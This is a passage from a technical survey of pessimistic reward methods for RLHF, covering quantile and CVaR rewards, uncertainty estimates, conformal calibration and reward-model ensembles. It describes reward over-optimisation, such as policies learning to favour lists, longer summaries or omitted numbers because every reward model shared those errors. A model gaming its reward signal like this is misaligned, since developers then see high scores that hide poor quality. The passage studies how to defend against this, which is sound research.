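The order reverses only when the quantile lies more than 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 standard deviations below the mean, where 0.5 is B's lead in mean reward and 0.8 is the gap between the standard deviations. This happens for τ below about 0.27. Lowering β makes the choice of reward matter more. At β = 0.1, the odds in favor of B are 148 under the means and 0.005 under the 0.1-quantiles.

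If the policy chooses only between these two responses, switching the reward from means to quantiles reduces how often it produces B from 73 to 26 per cent and lowers the average rating from 2.37 to 2.13. Since the means in this example are exact, the drop is a real loss of quality by the raters' own standard. A developer might accept that loss to avoid answers that some users find very poor, which is a preference about risk. The quantile reward does not reduce over-optimisation in this example, because a policy trained on exact means would not have over-optimised.

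A penalty that varies between responses can help a lot when the reward model makes mistakes. Yu and colleagues used best-of-N on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, and subtracted a penalty for responses unlike those a language model typically produces. With 512 candidates, accuracy was 71.5 per cent without the penalty and 81.1 per cent with it. Accuracy without the penalty had peaked at 79.3 per cent at a smaller N. But this penalty depended on how unfamiliar a response was, not on how much judgements of it varied.

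### An adversary who pays for pessimism

The quantile is one of several ways to turn a distribution of rewards into a single cautious number. Hahami and colleagues derive another by imagining an adversary. Let p be the distribution of a response's reward. The adversary can replace p with any other distribution q, at a price of β per nat of divergence from p. The response's effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

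r̃ = min over q of { E_q[r] + β · KL(q ‖ p) }.

To find the minimum, let C = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and define q* as p · exp(−r/β)/C, which is p with more weight on low rewards. Writing out the divergence between q and q* gives

E_q[r] + β · KL(q ‖ p) = β · KL(q ‖ q*) − β log C.

Only the first term on the right depends on q, and its lowest value is zero, at q = q*. Therefore

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the average runs over p. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the average of exp(−r/β) is exp(−μ/β + s²/(2β²)), so the effective reward is

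r̃ = μ − s²/(2β).

At β = 0.5, the adversary lowers B's mean from 2.5 to 0.5 and incurs a penalty of 1.0, so B's effective reward is 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5, compared with 1.96 for A. The odds of B to A are therefore exp(−0.46/0.5) = 0.40, close to the 0.35 under the quantile reward.

The two results are close only because of the numbers in the example. The quantile's penalty is proportional to s and does not depend on β, whereas the effective reward's penalty grows with s² and with 1/β. If the developer halves β to 0.25, the odds drop to 0.12 under the quantile and 0.003 under the effective reward. Hahami and colleagues use a single β for simplicity, but they note that the penalty for moving the policy and the penalty on the adversary serve separate purposes, so a developer can set them separately.

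The same paper derives an optimistic counterpart, β log E[exp(r/β)], by treating the choice of a response as Bayesian inference under an uncertain reward. For normal rewards, it adds s²/(2β) where the pessimistic formula subtracts it. B then scores 3.5 and A 2.04, and the odds of B over A rise to about 19. The penalty therefore comes from the decision to guard against an adversary, not from uncertainty about the reward alone.

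The pessimistic formula includes several rules for combining reward models as special cases. With λ = 1/β, it ranks responses in the same order as the exponential utility that Dorka used with the Quantile Reward Model. Its exponential makes it very sensitive to the lower tail. If a developer treated an asymmetric Laplace fit with τ = 0.1 and a scale of 0.5 as the exact reward distribution, the average of exp(−r/β) at β = 0.5 would be infinite and the effective reward would be minus infinity. This can't happen with real ratings, which have a lowest grade, but for heavy-tailed rewards Hahami and colleagues suggest a measure such as conditional value-at-risk.

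### How bad the worst ratings are

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the finance term for the lower-tail mean, the average of the lowest share τ of outcomes. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) develops a practical way to optimise it for investment portfolios. The paper works with losses, so the bad tail there is the upper one. The table compares CVaR at τ = 0.1 with the other measures for three responses, each rated by twenty people.

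| Ratings | Mean | 0.1-quantile | Effective reward, β = 0.5 | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| twenty 3s | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| nineteen 4s, one 2 | 3.9 | 4 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| nineteen 4s, one 0 | 3.8 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The 0.1-quantile is 4 whether the unhappy rater gives a 2 or a 0, because the quantile depends only on how many ratings fall below it, not on how low they are. Rockafellar and colleagues consider quantile regression "overly 'robust'" for this reason. With the quantile as the reward and β = 0.5, the policy produces the third response 7.4 times as often as the first. With CVaR as the reward, it produces the first response 7.4 times as often as the third.

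For normal ratings, CVaR at τ = 0.1 is the mean minus 1.755 standard deviations, which is 1.65 for A and 0.75 for B. The odds of B to A are then 0.16, the same as with the 0.04-quantile, so CVaR is equivalent to a stricter quantile when ratings are normal. The two measures can differ in substance only when the tails of the responses have different shapes, as in the table.

CVaR also behaves better when a reward combines several attributes. The weighted sum of the attributes' CVaRs never exceeds the CVaR of the total, whereas a sum of quantiles can be too high. In the earlier example with two rare flaws, the sum of the CVaRs at τ = 0.05 is 0.2 and the true value is 0.5, so the sum errs on the side of caution. This follows from a property called coherence, which *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* establishes even for distributions with jumps, including those of whole-number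 ratings.

Developers cannot train for CVaR by simply changing the loss. Rockafellar and colleagues note that no loss on individual outcomes has CVaR as the minimiser of its expected value, as the pinball loss has the quantile. But a formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev, rewritten for rewards, suggests a method in two steps:

CVaR = max over c of { c − E[(c − z)⁺]/τ }.

The maximum is at the τ-quantile, so a developer can fit the quantile q with the pinball loss and then train a second output, by ordinary least squares, on the targets q − (q − z)⁺/τ. For the response with two ratings of 1 and eight of 4, at τ = 0.3, q is 4. The targets are −6 twice and 4 eight times, which average to 2, the correct lower-tail mean. If q is wrong, the average cannot exceed the true CVaR, because the true quantile gives the maximum. With q = 2, it is 1.3. The drawback is that the targets are noisy when τ is small.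 At τ = 0.1, a rating one point further below q lowers its target by ten points, so the second output needs many ratings in the tail.

In work on RLHF, CVaR usually refers to the tail of a different distribution. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objective that averages the reward over the worst fraction of a policy's responses. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) likewise consider the whole distribution of a policy's safety costs, because a limit on the average cost can miss rare catastrophes. Their method requires this distribution to compare favourably with the reference policy's at every level, and developers can weight the levels to control CVaR and related measures.

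Such objectives can push the policy in the opposite direction from a reward based on a low quantile of judgements. Suppose each response is scored by its mean rating, and the policy produces A and B equally often. Its worst responses are then all A, which scores 2.0. To raise the average of the worst tenth, the policy has to produce A less than a tenth of the time and instead produce B, the response on which raters disagree.

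## Does the lower quantile fall on unfamiliar responses?

A reward model has to score responses unlike those that people rated, and optimisation moves the policy towards such responses. A low quantile would counter over-optimisation if it fell as responses became less familiar, but nothing in the pinball loss makes it fall.

### Judgement spread and model uncertainty

A standard identity separates the two quantities. Let z be the rating of a response, and let θ stand for the network's parameters, which limited data leave partly in doubt. The appendix of *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty estimates in reward models, writes the total variance as

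Var[z] = Var_θ(E[z | θ]) + E_θ(Var[z | θ]).

The first term, the variation in the predicted mean from one plausible θ to another, is model uncertainty. The second is judgement spread.

If the training data contain plenty of responses like the one with two ratings of 1 and eight of 4, every plausible network predicts a mean of 3.4 and a variance of 1.44 for it, and all of that variance is judgement spread. Suppose half the plausible networks predict a mean of 3.5 for an unfamiliar response and half predict 1.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its judgement spread is only 0.25, and its model uncertainty is 1.0. Training a single network with the pinball loss gives a single θ. At τ = 0.1 and with normal ratings, the unfamiliar response scores either 2.9 or 0.9, depending on which mean the network learned. The familiar response scores 1. Best-of-N over many such unfamiliar responses will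 pick one that scored 2.9.

In *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning*, Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz (2018) used separate methods to measure judgement spread and to detect unfamiliar inputs. They measured spread as the distance between an upper and a lower quantile, both predicted by one network trained with the pinball loss at all quantile levels. Their detector for unfamiliar inputs doesn't use quantiles. It is a set of small functions trained to output zero on the features of every training example and constrained to differ from one another. An output far from zero flags an input unlike the training data.

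In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) trained networks to estimate depth from photographs. They used a Laplace loss with a learned scale, which is the τ = ½ case of the asymmetric Laplace likelihood. They estimated model uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much its predictions changed. The learned noise variance was 0.485 on test images from the training dataset and 0.461 on indoor scenes from another dataset, so the learned scale did not increase on the unfamiliar images. Model uncertainty rose from 2.78 to 4.87, and from 7.73 to 15.0 when the networks were trained on a quarter of the data.

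### A reward that grows with length

Suppose the training responses have between 100 and 500 tokens, and their ratings are normal with mean 1 + 0.004 × length and standard deviation 0.5. A linear model trained by least squares learns the mean line. The same model trained with the pinball loss at τ = 0.1 learns a parallel line 0.64 lower. At 2,000 tokens, the first predicts a rating of 9.0 and the second 8.36, regardless of how raters would score an answer that long. Since the gap is the same at every length, the two rewards lead to the same policy.

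The extrapolation error behind quantile crossing can even put the quantile above the mean. Let the standard deviation shrink with length, as 0.9 − 0.0015 × length, so that it falls from 0.75 at 100 tokens to 0.15 at 500. The 0.1-quantile is then

1 + 0.004 × length − 1.28 × (0.9 − 0.0015 × length) ≈ −0.15 + 0.0059 × length.

This line is below the mean throughout the training data and fits the ratings there perfectly. It crosses the mean line at 600 tokens, where the extrapolated standard deviation reaches zero, and rises to about 11.7 at 2,000 tokens. Beyond the crossing, the quantile reward is more optimistic than the mean, and it increases almost 1.5 times as fast with length. If a 500-token answer and a 2,000-token answer are equally likely under the reference policy, then at β = 1 the optimal policy makes the longer one about 400 times as likely as the shorter one under the mean reward,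 and about 7,200 times as likely under the quantile reward.

Shrinking spread is a plausible assumption because ratings have little room to vary near the top of a bounded scale, and optimisation most strongly increases the features associated with high ratings. A real network is nonlinear, and its predictions may level off or turn down beyond its training data, but the loss does not determine which.

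Collecting more ratings of the same kind does not solve the problem either. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that, even with unlimited data, a reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly converges to the best approximation on the reference policy's responses. This generally differs from the best one on the optimised policy's responses. The paper's remedy is to retrain the reward model at intervals, weighting each comparison by how much more likely the current policy is to produce both responses than the starting policy was. This beat standard training in summarisation and chatbot experiments. In the length example, however, the weights could only increase the influence of the 500-token answers, since the dataset has nothing longer.

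### When spread and unfamiliarity coincide

Raters may disagree more about strange responses than about ordinary ones. If the standard deviation in the example grows with length, as 0.1 + 0.0015 × length, the quantile line gives 5.0 at 2,000 tokens, well below the mean line's 9.0. A network that has learned to associate odd features with disagreement could extrapolate that association beyond its training data, and a low quantile would then penalise unfamiliar responses, as intended.

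Kendall and Gal's results offer some support. Noise and model uncertainty, when each was modelled alone, ranked pixels by confidence in much the same way, which suggested to them that each can partly compensate for the other. When they tested a model for labelling objects in street scenes on indoor images, its noise estimate rose from 0.111 to 0.264, although they conclude that this estimate does not increase on unfamiliar data. Model uncertainty rose almost ninefold over the same change, so it was the much stronger signal.

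The spread also has to grow quickly with length. At the rate above, the quantile still rises from 1.9 at 500 tokens to 5.0 at 2,000, so the policy still learns to write longer answers. The quantile would fall with length only if the standard deviation grew by more than 0.31 per hundred tokens. Raters would then already disagree widely about the longest answers in the training data, and a developer could see the problem before optimising anything.

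### Taking the quantile over models

A better defence of quantiles is to take them over the predictions of many plausible reward models, such as the members of an ensemble or samples from a Bayesian posterior. The developer then scores each response by a low quantile of those predictions. This penalises model uncertainty directly, and each model can use an ordinary symmetric loss.

Under the usual assumptions for pairwise data, a "lower quantile of the reward" can only mean a quantile over θ. As the appendix of *RewardUQ* explains, the Bradley–Terry model attributes the randomness in a label to the comparison, which works like the toss of a biased coin. The reward behind the coin's bias is a fixed number, so it has model uncertainty but no judgement spread. Some researchers instead assume normal noise in the rewards, as in distributional preference learning, which gives a reward both kinds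 of variation.

The simplest Bayesian method in the framework keeps the language model frozen and fits a linear reward on its features. If z now stands for the feature vector of a response, its uncertainty is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z),

where H adds up, over the training pairs, the products (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ, plus a small constant on the diagonal. H is large in directions where the training pairs differed a lot, so u is small there and large in directions the data never explored. Swapping the winner and loser of every pair leaves H unchanged. This u therefore ignores the judgements entirely, and it is blind to the disagreement that the pinball loss detects. It also has a weakness of its own, since an odd response gets a small u if the frozen network happens to give it familiar features.

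In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) turn such an error bar into a reward without needing a skewed loss. They use maximum likelihood to fit a linear reward and a function for how reliably different annotators choose the better answer, then derive a confidence interval for each response's reward. Their pessimistic best-of-N picks the response with the highest lower limit. Under their assumptions, the expected gap in reward between that response and the best candidate shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

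*RewardUQ* compares four methods for putting error bars on a learned reward: an ensemble of small output networks, an ensemble of lightly fine-tuned models, random dropout in a model trained by direct preference optimisation, and the Bayesian linear reward. Each method gives an interval for every response, and a prediction counts as confident when the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. The main score rises with confident correct predictions on RewardBench and falls with confident wrong ones. The base models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the three training sets had 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons.

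The Bayesian linear reward did best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks on one training set. The base model's size and starting point mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that freeze the base model did much better when it was already tuned for reward modelling, which most earlier studies had not tried. The gains from size levelled off, which the paper attributes to over-confidence in larger models. The study did not optimise a policy, so it does not show whether the intervals widen on the responses that an optimised policy finds.

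The length example gives a reason for caution. The standard deviation is again a constant 0.5, and the ratings are spread evenly over lengths from 100 to 500 tokens. A developer computes the 0.1-quantile, over all plausible curves, of the predicted mean at 2,000 tokens. The curves are centred on the true line within the data, but the quantile at 2,000 tokens depends on which curves the developer allows.

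| Curves allowed | 100 ratings | 10,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| Quadratics | −6.5 | 7.5 |

With quadratics and 100 ratings, the lower bound for the 2,000-token answer falls sharply, as it should, and the answer ranks far below a 500-token one at 2.8. With straight lines, the bound barely moves. Even with quadratics, 10,000 ratings of short answers make the predictions for long answers confident again, although no rater has seen a long answer. In both cases the uncertainty is too small because it covers only the possibilities that the model class includes.

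*The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) reports that measured model uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks collapsed when the network had very many parameters, and sometimes also when it had little training data. One might expect large networks to be suitably uncertain, since they can represent many different functions.

### Calibration on held-out ratings

Conformal calibration corrects a predicted bound without assuming the model that produced it is accurate. The developer sets aside n rated responses and computes the overshoot for each, which is the predicted quantile minus the actual rating. The adjusted bound is the predicted quantile minus c, where c is the k-th smallest overshoot and k is (1 − τ)(n + 1) rounded up.

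With 99 held-out ratings and τ = 0.1, c is the 90th smallest overshoot. If the next response comes from the same distribution, its overshoot is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. Its rating is therefore at or above the adjusted bound with probability at least 90 per cent. This argument works for any predictor, however inaccurate. *Is novelty predictable?* (2023), a paper on protein design, gives the intuition that errors on new cases come from the same distribution as errors on the calibration cases.

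This adjustment has no effect on a policy, though, because it subtracts the same c from every response. The 90 per cent is also an average over responses, so it need not hold for unfamiliar ones. *CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025) simulated this problem with two-sided intervals. Calibrated quantile regression covered the right share of outcomes where data were dense and too few where they were sparse. Ensemble intervals covered slightly too few outcomes in dense regions and grew too wide outside them.

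Azizi and colleagues combine the two, with an interval of half-width

a × judgement spread + b × model uncertainty,

and choose a and b on held-out data. Unlike a constant shift, this can reorder responses. In a study of house prices, the calibrated ratio of model uncertainty to spread was 0.03 when the model saw only two features of each house, 7.7 when it saw all of them, and 250 when it saw all of them for a fifth of the houses. Much of what had looked like irreducible spread was missing information, as with the frozen features of the Quantile Reward Model. But the held-out data that set a and b resemble the training data. A developer who tunes them on the reference policy's responses learns little about how large b should be elsewhere.

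### How optimisation breaks the guarantee

Choosing the response with the highest lower bound can make a valid bound unreliable, even if every response is familiar. Suppose all responses deserve a 3, and the model randomly gives nine tenths of them a lower bound of 2.5 and the rest a lower bound of 4. The bound holds for 90 per cent of responses, as intended. But best-of-20 picks a response with a false bound whenever the candidates include one, so the bound holds for the chosen response only 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares the problem to selective inference, in which researchers use the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it.

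Training a policy also changes the responses themselves. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) defines the general case, in which a model is used to design new inputs, so those inputs depend on the model's training data. Prediction intervals can be corrected for this dependence, and the corrected intervals widen as the designs move away from the training data. The corrected interval for a given protein depends on which algorithm proposed it.

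Even corrected intervals lose their guarantee if the developer then uses them to choose the policy. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that this makes the policy depend on the calibration data in a new way. They calibrate the policy instead of the score. Starting from a policy known to be safe, they record which of its responses break a rule and weight each record by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the safe policy's. They cap that ratio, starting from a cautious value and raising it only as far as the estimated violation rate allows. At deployment, the system rejects some samples from the optimised policy to respect the cap. Under certain stability conditions, the violation rate stays below the chosen limit in finite samples, even if the reward model is wrong.

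That protection requires a lot of data. Suppose the new policy concentrates on responses that make up 1 in 400 of the safe policy's output, a divergence of 6 nats. A calibration set of 1,000 responses then contains only two or three of the kind the new policy favors.

A low quantile is a sound objective for some decisions. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) proves that an optimal way to maximise a low quantile of utility is to choose the action with the best worst case within a well-designed prediction set. In the paper's medical example, the unknown is the patient's diagnosis, cases come from a fixed distribution, and the doctor knows how good each treatment is for each diagnosis. For a language model's policy, however, the value of the action itself is unknown, and the choice of action determines which unknown value matters.

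### Conformal pessimism in LatentCP-DPO

In *LatentCP-DPO*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) add conformal calibration to direct preference optimisation. They train a pilot policy on part of the labelled comparisons and use the rest to calibrate which outcomes are plausible for a new pair: a wins, b wins, or either could win. They convert each set of plausible outcomes into a range for the true reward margin. They then train the final policy on pairs that need no labels, maximising its expected log-likelihood under the worst margin in that range.

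Two numbers control the caution. The outcome sets may miss the actual winner with probability γ, and the margin ranges may miss the true margin with probability α, which is larger. If only "a wins" is plausible, the range contains every margin of at least log((α − γ)/γ). With m for the policy's own margin in favour of a, the objective for m ≥ 0 becomes

log σ(m) − (γ/α) · m.

The objective is highest when the policy assigns probability 1 − γ/α to response a winning. At α = 0.3 and γ = 0.04, that probability is 87 per cent, whereas ordinary training would push it towards one. If either outcome is plausible, the best margin is zero, and the policy keeps the reference policy's odds between the two responses.

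The coverage guarantee assumes that calibration pairs and new pairs are exchangeable (any ordering of them is equally likely) and that the Bradley–Terry model, or its extension to rankings, is correct. If the real preference probabilities differ from the model's by Δ on average, the chance of missing the true margin can rise from α to α(1 + Δ/γ). At α = 0.3 and γ = 0.04, an average error of 2 percentage points can raise it from 30 to 45 per cent. Liu and colleagues also bound the final policy's loss, using a coefficient for how well accuracy on the compared pairs carries over to the responses that policies generate. This coefficient can be very large when coverage is poor.

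For pairs, the calibrated set depends only on the size of the pilot's margin, so an unfamiliar response counts as a clear winner if the pilot wrongly rates it far above the other response. Such errors are consistent with the guarantee, which holds on average over pairs like those in the calibration data.

Liu and colleagues prove that the bias from caution can remain however many unlabelled pairs are added. In a simulation, the loss fell from 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ with 128 pairs to 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ with about a million, almost exactly the lower limit they had calculated.

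The gains on language models are small. With Qwen3-8B and rankings of six responses, the method predicted 66.6 per cent of pairwise preferences correctly, compared with 66.5 per cent for ordinary direct preference optimisation, and its calibrated sets of plausible rankings were 2.8 per cent smaller. On human comparisons from HelpSteer2, a model with half a billion parameters reached 59.7 per cent against 58.4. Responses to 128 prompts scored 0.1247 against 0.1238 under the reward model ArmoRM.

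The difference is clearer with noisy labels. Liu and colleagues flipped 20 per cent of the training labels and left the test labels alone. Between the fourth and eighth pass over the data, the accuracy of ordinary training fell from 57.1 to 54.1 per cent, while that of LatentCP-DPO stayed near 57.4. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, the objective's target on clear pairs was 80 per cent confidence, which equals the share of labels left unflipped. On those pairs, the objective is algebraically the same as training on labels softened from 1 to 0.8, a common and much simpler defence against noise. The test did not include that baseline, so it cannot show how much the conformal step contributed.

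Over-fitting to wrong labels is also a different failure from over-optimisation. The policies in these experiments learned from a fixed set of responses. Liu and colleagues leave online optimisation, where a policy learns from responses it generates itself, to future work.

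## How do other pessimistic reward methods compare?

Several methods lower the score or probability of responses that the training data hardly cover, and none of them needs a skewed loss. They use disagreement among reward models, an adversary that chooses the reward, a measure of distance, or a cap on the policy. Researchers have optimised against most of these methods and checked the results with a gold reward or known correct answers, but they have not yet tested the single low quantile this way.

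### Five reward models instead of one

A developer can train several reward models and distrust any response on which they differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five Bradley–Terry models on identical data. Only the random seed differed, which changed the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. They combined the five scores by one of two conservative rules:

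- minimum: min(r₁, …, r₅)
- mean minus variance: r̄ − λ · Var(r₁, …, r₅)

Suppose the five models score a familiar response 3.0 each and an unfamiliar one 6, 2, 3, 1 and 5. The unfamiliar response has the higher mean, 3.4, but its minimum is 1, and its mean minus λ times its variance is 1.7 with λ = 0.5. Both rules therefore rank the familiar response higher. For normal rewards, the variance rule is the effective reward derived earlier, with λ = 1/(2β). This rule depends on the units of the reward, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

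Coste and colleagues followed the experimental design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They also repeated the experiment with a quarter of the training labels reversed, to imitate the rate at which human annotators disagree. They ran best-of-N up to N = 12,500, about 8.4 nats. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' final gold reward was roughly 30 per cent higher than the average single model's with clean labels, and roughly 75 per cent higher with noisy ones. Under noise, the gold reward still peaked and fell when the proxy was the mean of the five models, but it did not fall under either conservative rule.

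The decline in gold reward was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two rules reduced the decline but did not remove it. Adding a small penalty (β = 0.01) removed it with no visible loss of performance. A single reward model needed β = 0.2 to avoid the decline, and its final gold reward was much lower.

The variance penalty limited how far the policy moved towards responses on which the five models differed. With noisy labels, the variance among the models grew about 2.5-fold when a policy was trained against their mean, but by only 20 per cent when the penalty was applied.

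This variance measures model uncertainty, not the spread of raters' judgements. Reversed labels did raise it before optimisation began, presumably because noisy data make the fit depend more on chance. But if the models had unlimited data and could fit it, all five would agree, however divided the raters were.

Training and running five models takes about five times as much compute as one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the compute by using a single network with three output heads. In PPO runs with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this network reached a gold reward similar to that of three separate models.

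Taking the minimum across an ensemble can fail because the absolute level of each member's Bradley–Terry reward is arbitrary. If one member scores two responses 2 and 1 and another scores them 11 and 12, the minimum comes from the first member for both responses, and the second member's opposite preference has no effect. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point this out in *Helping or Herding?* and add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which keeps each member's arbitrary offset close to zero.

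### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion than Coste and colleagues. They used human preference labels for dialogue and summarisation, and varied pretraining as well as fine-tuning. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. The 25 reward models for each size and task were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

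Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members shared one. In best-of-N summarisation with the 3-billion-parameter models, responses chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3 per cent of the time on average, as judged by a larger reward model. Ensembles that averaged their members' scores won 87.3 per cent of the time with shared pretraining and 90 per cent with separate pretraining. Of the rules tested for combining scores, the mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum generally did worse. Conservative rules had a slight lead only with the smaller summarisation models. Similarly, Coste and colleagues found that conservative rules clearly beat the mean in best-of-N only when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

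Some failures persisted with every ensemble. About 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected responses in the dialogue data contained lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of responses did. Summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the source. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with few claims is rarely wrong. All five ensemble members rewarded these habits, so neither their minimum score nor the variance between their scores revealed the problem.

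Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a theoretical account of both the gains and the failures. They treat the reward models as independent draws from a training procedure and define r̄ as the average reward over infinitely many runs. As the ensemble grows to n members, the gold reward of the policy trained on their mean approaches that of the policy trained on r̄, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n. If r̄ equals the gold reward, the ensemble's policy approaches the best possible one. If the procedure makes every model mistakenly favour lists, r̄ contains the same mistake, and adding members does not remove it. The theorem covers the mean but not the conservative rules, and the worst-case constant in its bound is very large under strong optimisation (about 110,000 with rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.2).

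Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each model's error on a response into a shared part c and an individual part u. With J models and independent parts,

- variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J
- expected variance among the models = (J − 1)/J · Var(u)

The second line does not contain c. If all models over-rate a response by 2 points, the variance of its scores stays the same and their minimum rises by 2 points. No rule can fix this using the scores alone, because a response with quality 3 and a shared error of 2 gets the same scores as one with quality 5 and no shared error. A developer needs outside evidence, such as a check of the answer, to tell the two apart.

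The split also shows how quickly the benefit of adding models shrinks. Suppose each model's errors are normal with variance 1, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of one half. Afrin and Shihab show that the winner of best-of-K is then overrated by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v is the variance of the mean's error. At K = 100 this bound is 3.0 points for one model, 2.4 for five and 2.1 for infinitely many. In one of their tests on real judges, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges.

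They also compared six ways of combining five real judges, using GSM8K mathematics problems and 32 candidate answers per problem from a small model. At least one candidate was correct for 44 of the 120 test problems. Of these 44, the mean picked a correct answer for 12, the minimum and the variance penalty for 13 each, and the best single judge for 9. The one-problem difference between the mean and the two pessimistic methods is well within chance. Averaged over all possible panels, using five judges instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8). Most of the ensemble's benefit in this test therefore came from averaging, and pessimism added little detectable benefit.

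### A reward chosen by an adversary

An ensemble samples a few of the rewards that fit the data. An adversary can search for the one that makes the policy look worst. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, choose the policy π that maximises

min over r of { η · ( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) + L(r) }.

L(r) is the average Bradley–Terry loss on the recorded comparisons. E_base[r] is the average reward of a baseline policy, such as the distribution of chosen responses in the data. The baseline is included because comparisons determine only differences in reward. The adversary lowers the policy's reward relative to the baseline, but L(r) penalizes it for contradicting the comparisons.

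A simple case shows how this penalises thin data. Take one prompt, a policy that always gives response a and a baseline that always gives response b. Comparisons of a with b make up a share s of the dataset, and a wins a fraction p of them. If the adversary can set the margin m between a and b freely, the terms containing m are

η·m − s·( p log σ(m) + (1 − p) log σ(−m) ).

The derivative is η + s(σ(m) − p), which is zero at σ(m) = p − η/s. With p = 0.6 and η = 0.01, the adversary predicts that a beats b with probability 0.58 if the pair makes up half the dataset. If the pair makes up a twentieth of the dataset, the probability is 0.40, so a ranks below b. If a never appears in the data, its reward can fall to the lowest value the reward class allows.

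Disagreement among raters does not change the penalty. The win probability falls by η/s whether response a wins 60 or 90 per cent of its comparisons. Liu and colleagues set η in proportion to 1/√N for N comparisons, so the penalty shrinks as data accumulate, as it does in lower confidence bounds for multi-armed bandits. A neural network cannot adjust each margin separately, so its penalty also depends on which responses it treats as similar.

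The method is simple to run because the adversary disappears from the final formula. If the class of rewards meets certain conditions, such as being convex, the order of the maximum and the minimum can be swapped. For a given reward, the best policy then follows from the exponential formula, and the inner maximum is β log Z(x) minus the baseline's average reward. Writing the reward in terms of its optimal policy turns this into the baseline's average of −β log π(y | x), plus a term that does not depend on π. The training loss is therefore

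loss of direct preference optimisation + ηβ · E_base[−log π(y | x)].

The second term is ordinary fine-tuning on the baseline's responses. Suppose there are three possible responses, a, b and c, and the data contain only one comparison, in which a beats b. Direct preference optimisation minimises its loss when b has probability zero, however the rest is divided between a and c. A policy that produces c half the time therefore minimises this loss, even if c is terrible. The second term rules out such a policy by pushing the probability of a to one.

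Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's shortfall in gold reward, relative to any policy the data cover, shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The bound contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the range of the rewards. For R = 5 that factor is about 22,000, so the bound becomes useful only with more than 7 million comparisons. In their experiments with 7-billion-parameter chat models, the method beat direct preference optimisation on two standard chat benchmarks.

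Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, tested the same method on summarisation and found the opposite. Its summaries won 34.0 per cent of comparisons with human-written ones, against 38.8 per cent for direct preference optimisation. They argue that the KL penalty makes it too cautious, and they propose a method called PET (pessimistic reward fine-tuning) that drops the penalty. PET starts from an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to minimise

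E[r of the best-of-n response under r] − E[r of a reference response] + w · L(r),

where the weight w keeps the reward consistent with the comparisons. At each step the method draws 64 responses to a prompt, finds the one with the highest current reward and lowers it relative to a reference response. A response that reached the top by mistake sinks unless the comparisons support its score. The developer can then train a policy on the finished reward in the usual way.

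The table shows the win rates of a 1-billion-parameter policy against human summaries after PPO training, as judged by a 32-billion-parameter language model. Divergence from the reference policy is in brackets.

| Reward | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40.2% (9) | 7.2% (193) |
| PET | 36.0% (12) | 40.8% (114) |

Without a KL penalty, training collapsed with the plain reward but not with PET's. This supports the claim that a pessimistic reward can replace the penalty. It is much weaker evidence that pessimism gives better summaries, since the plain reward with an ordinary KL penalty came within 0.6 points of PET. The win rates were also measured at the end of training, so they do not show whether quality had peaked earlier.

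In a better test of quality, the policy had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The same classifier labelled the training comparisons and scored the results, so the true reward was known. PET reached 98.3 per cent positive sentiment, compared with 95.0 for direct preference optimisation and 91.8 for PPO on the plain reward with a KL penalty.

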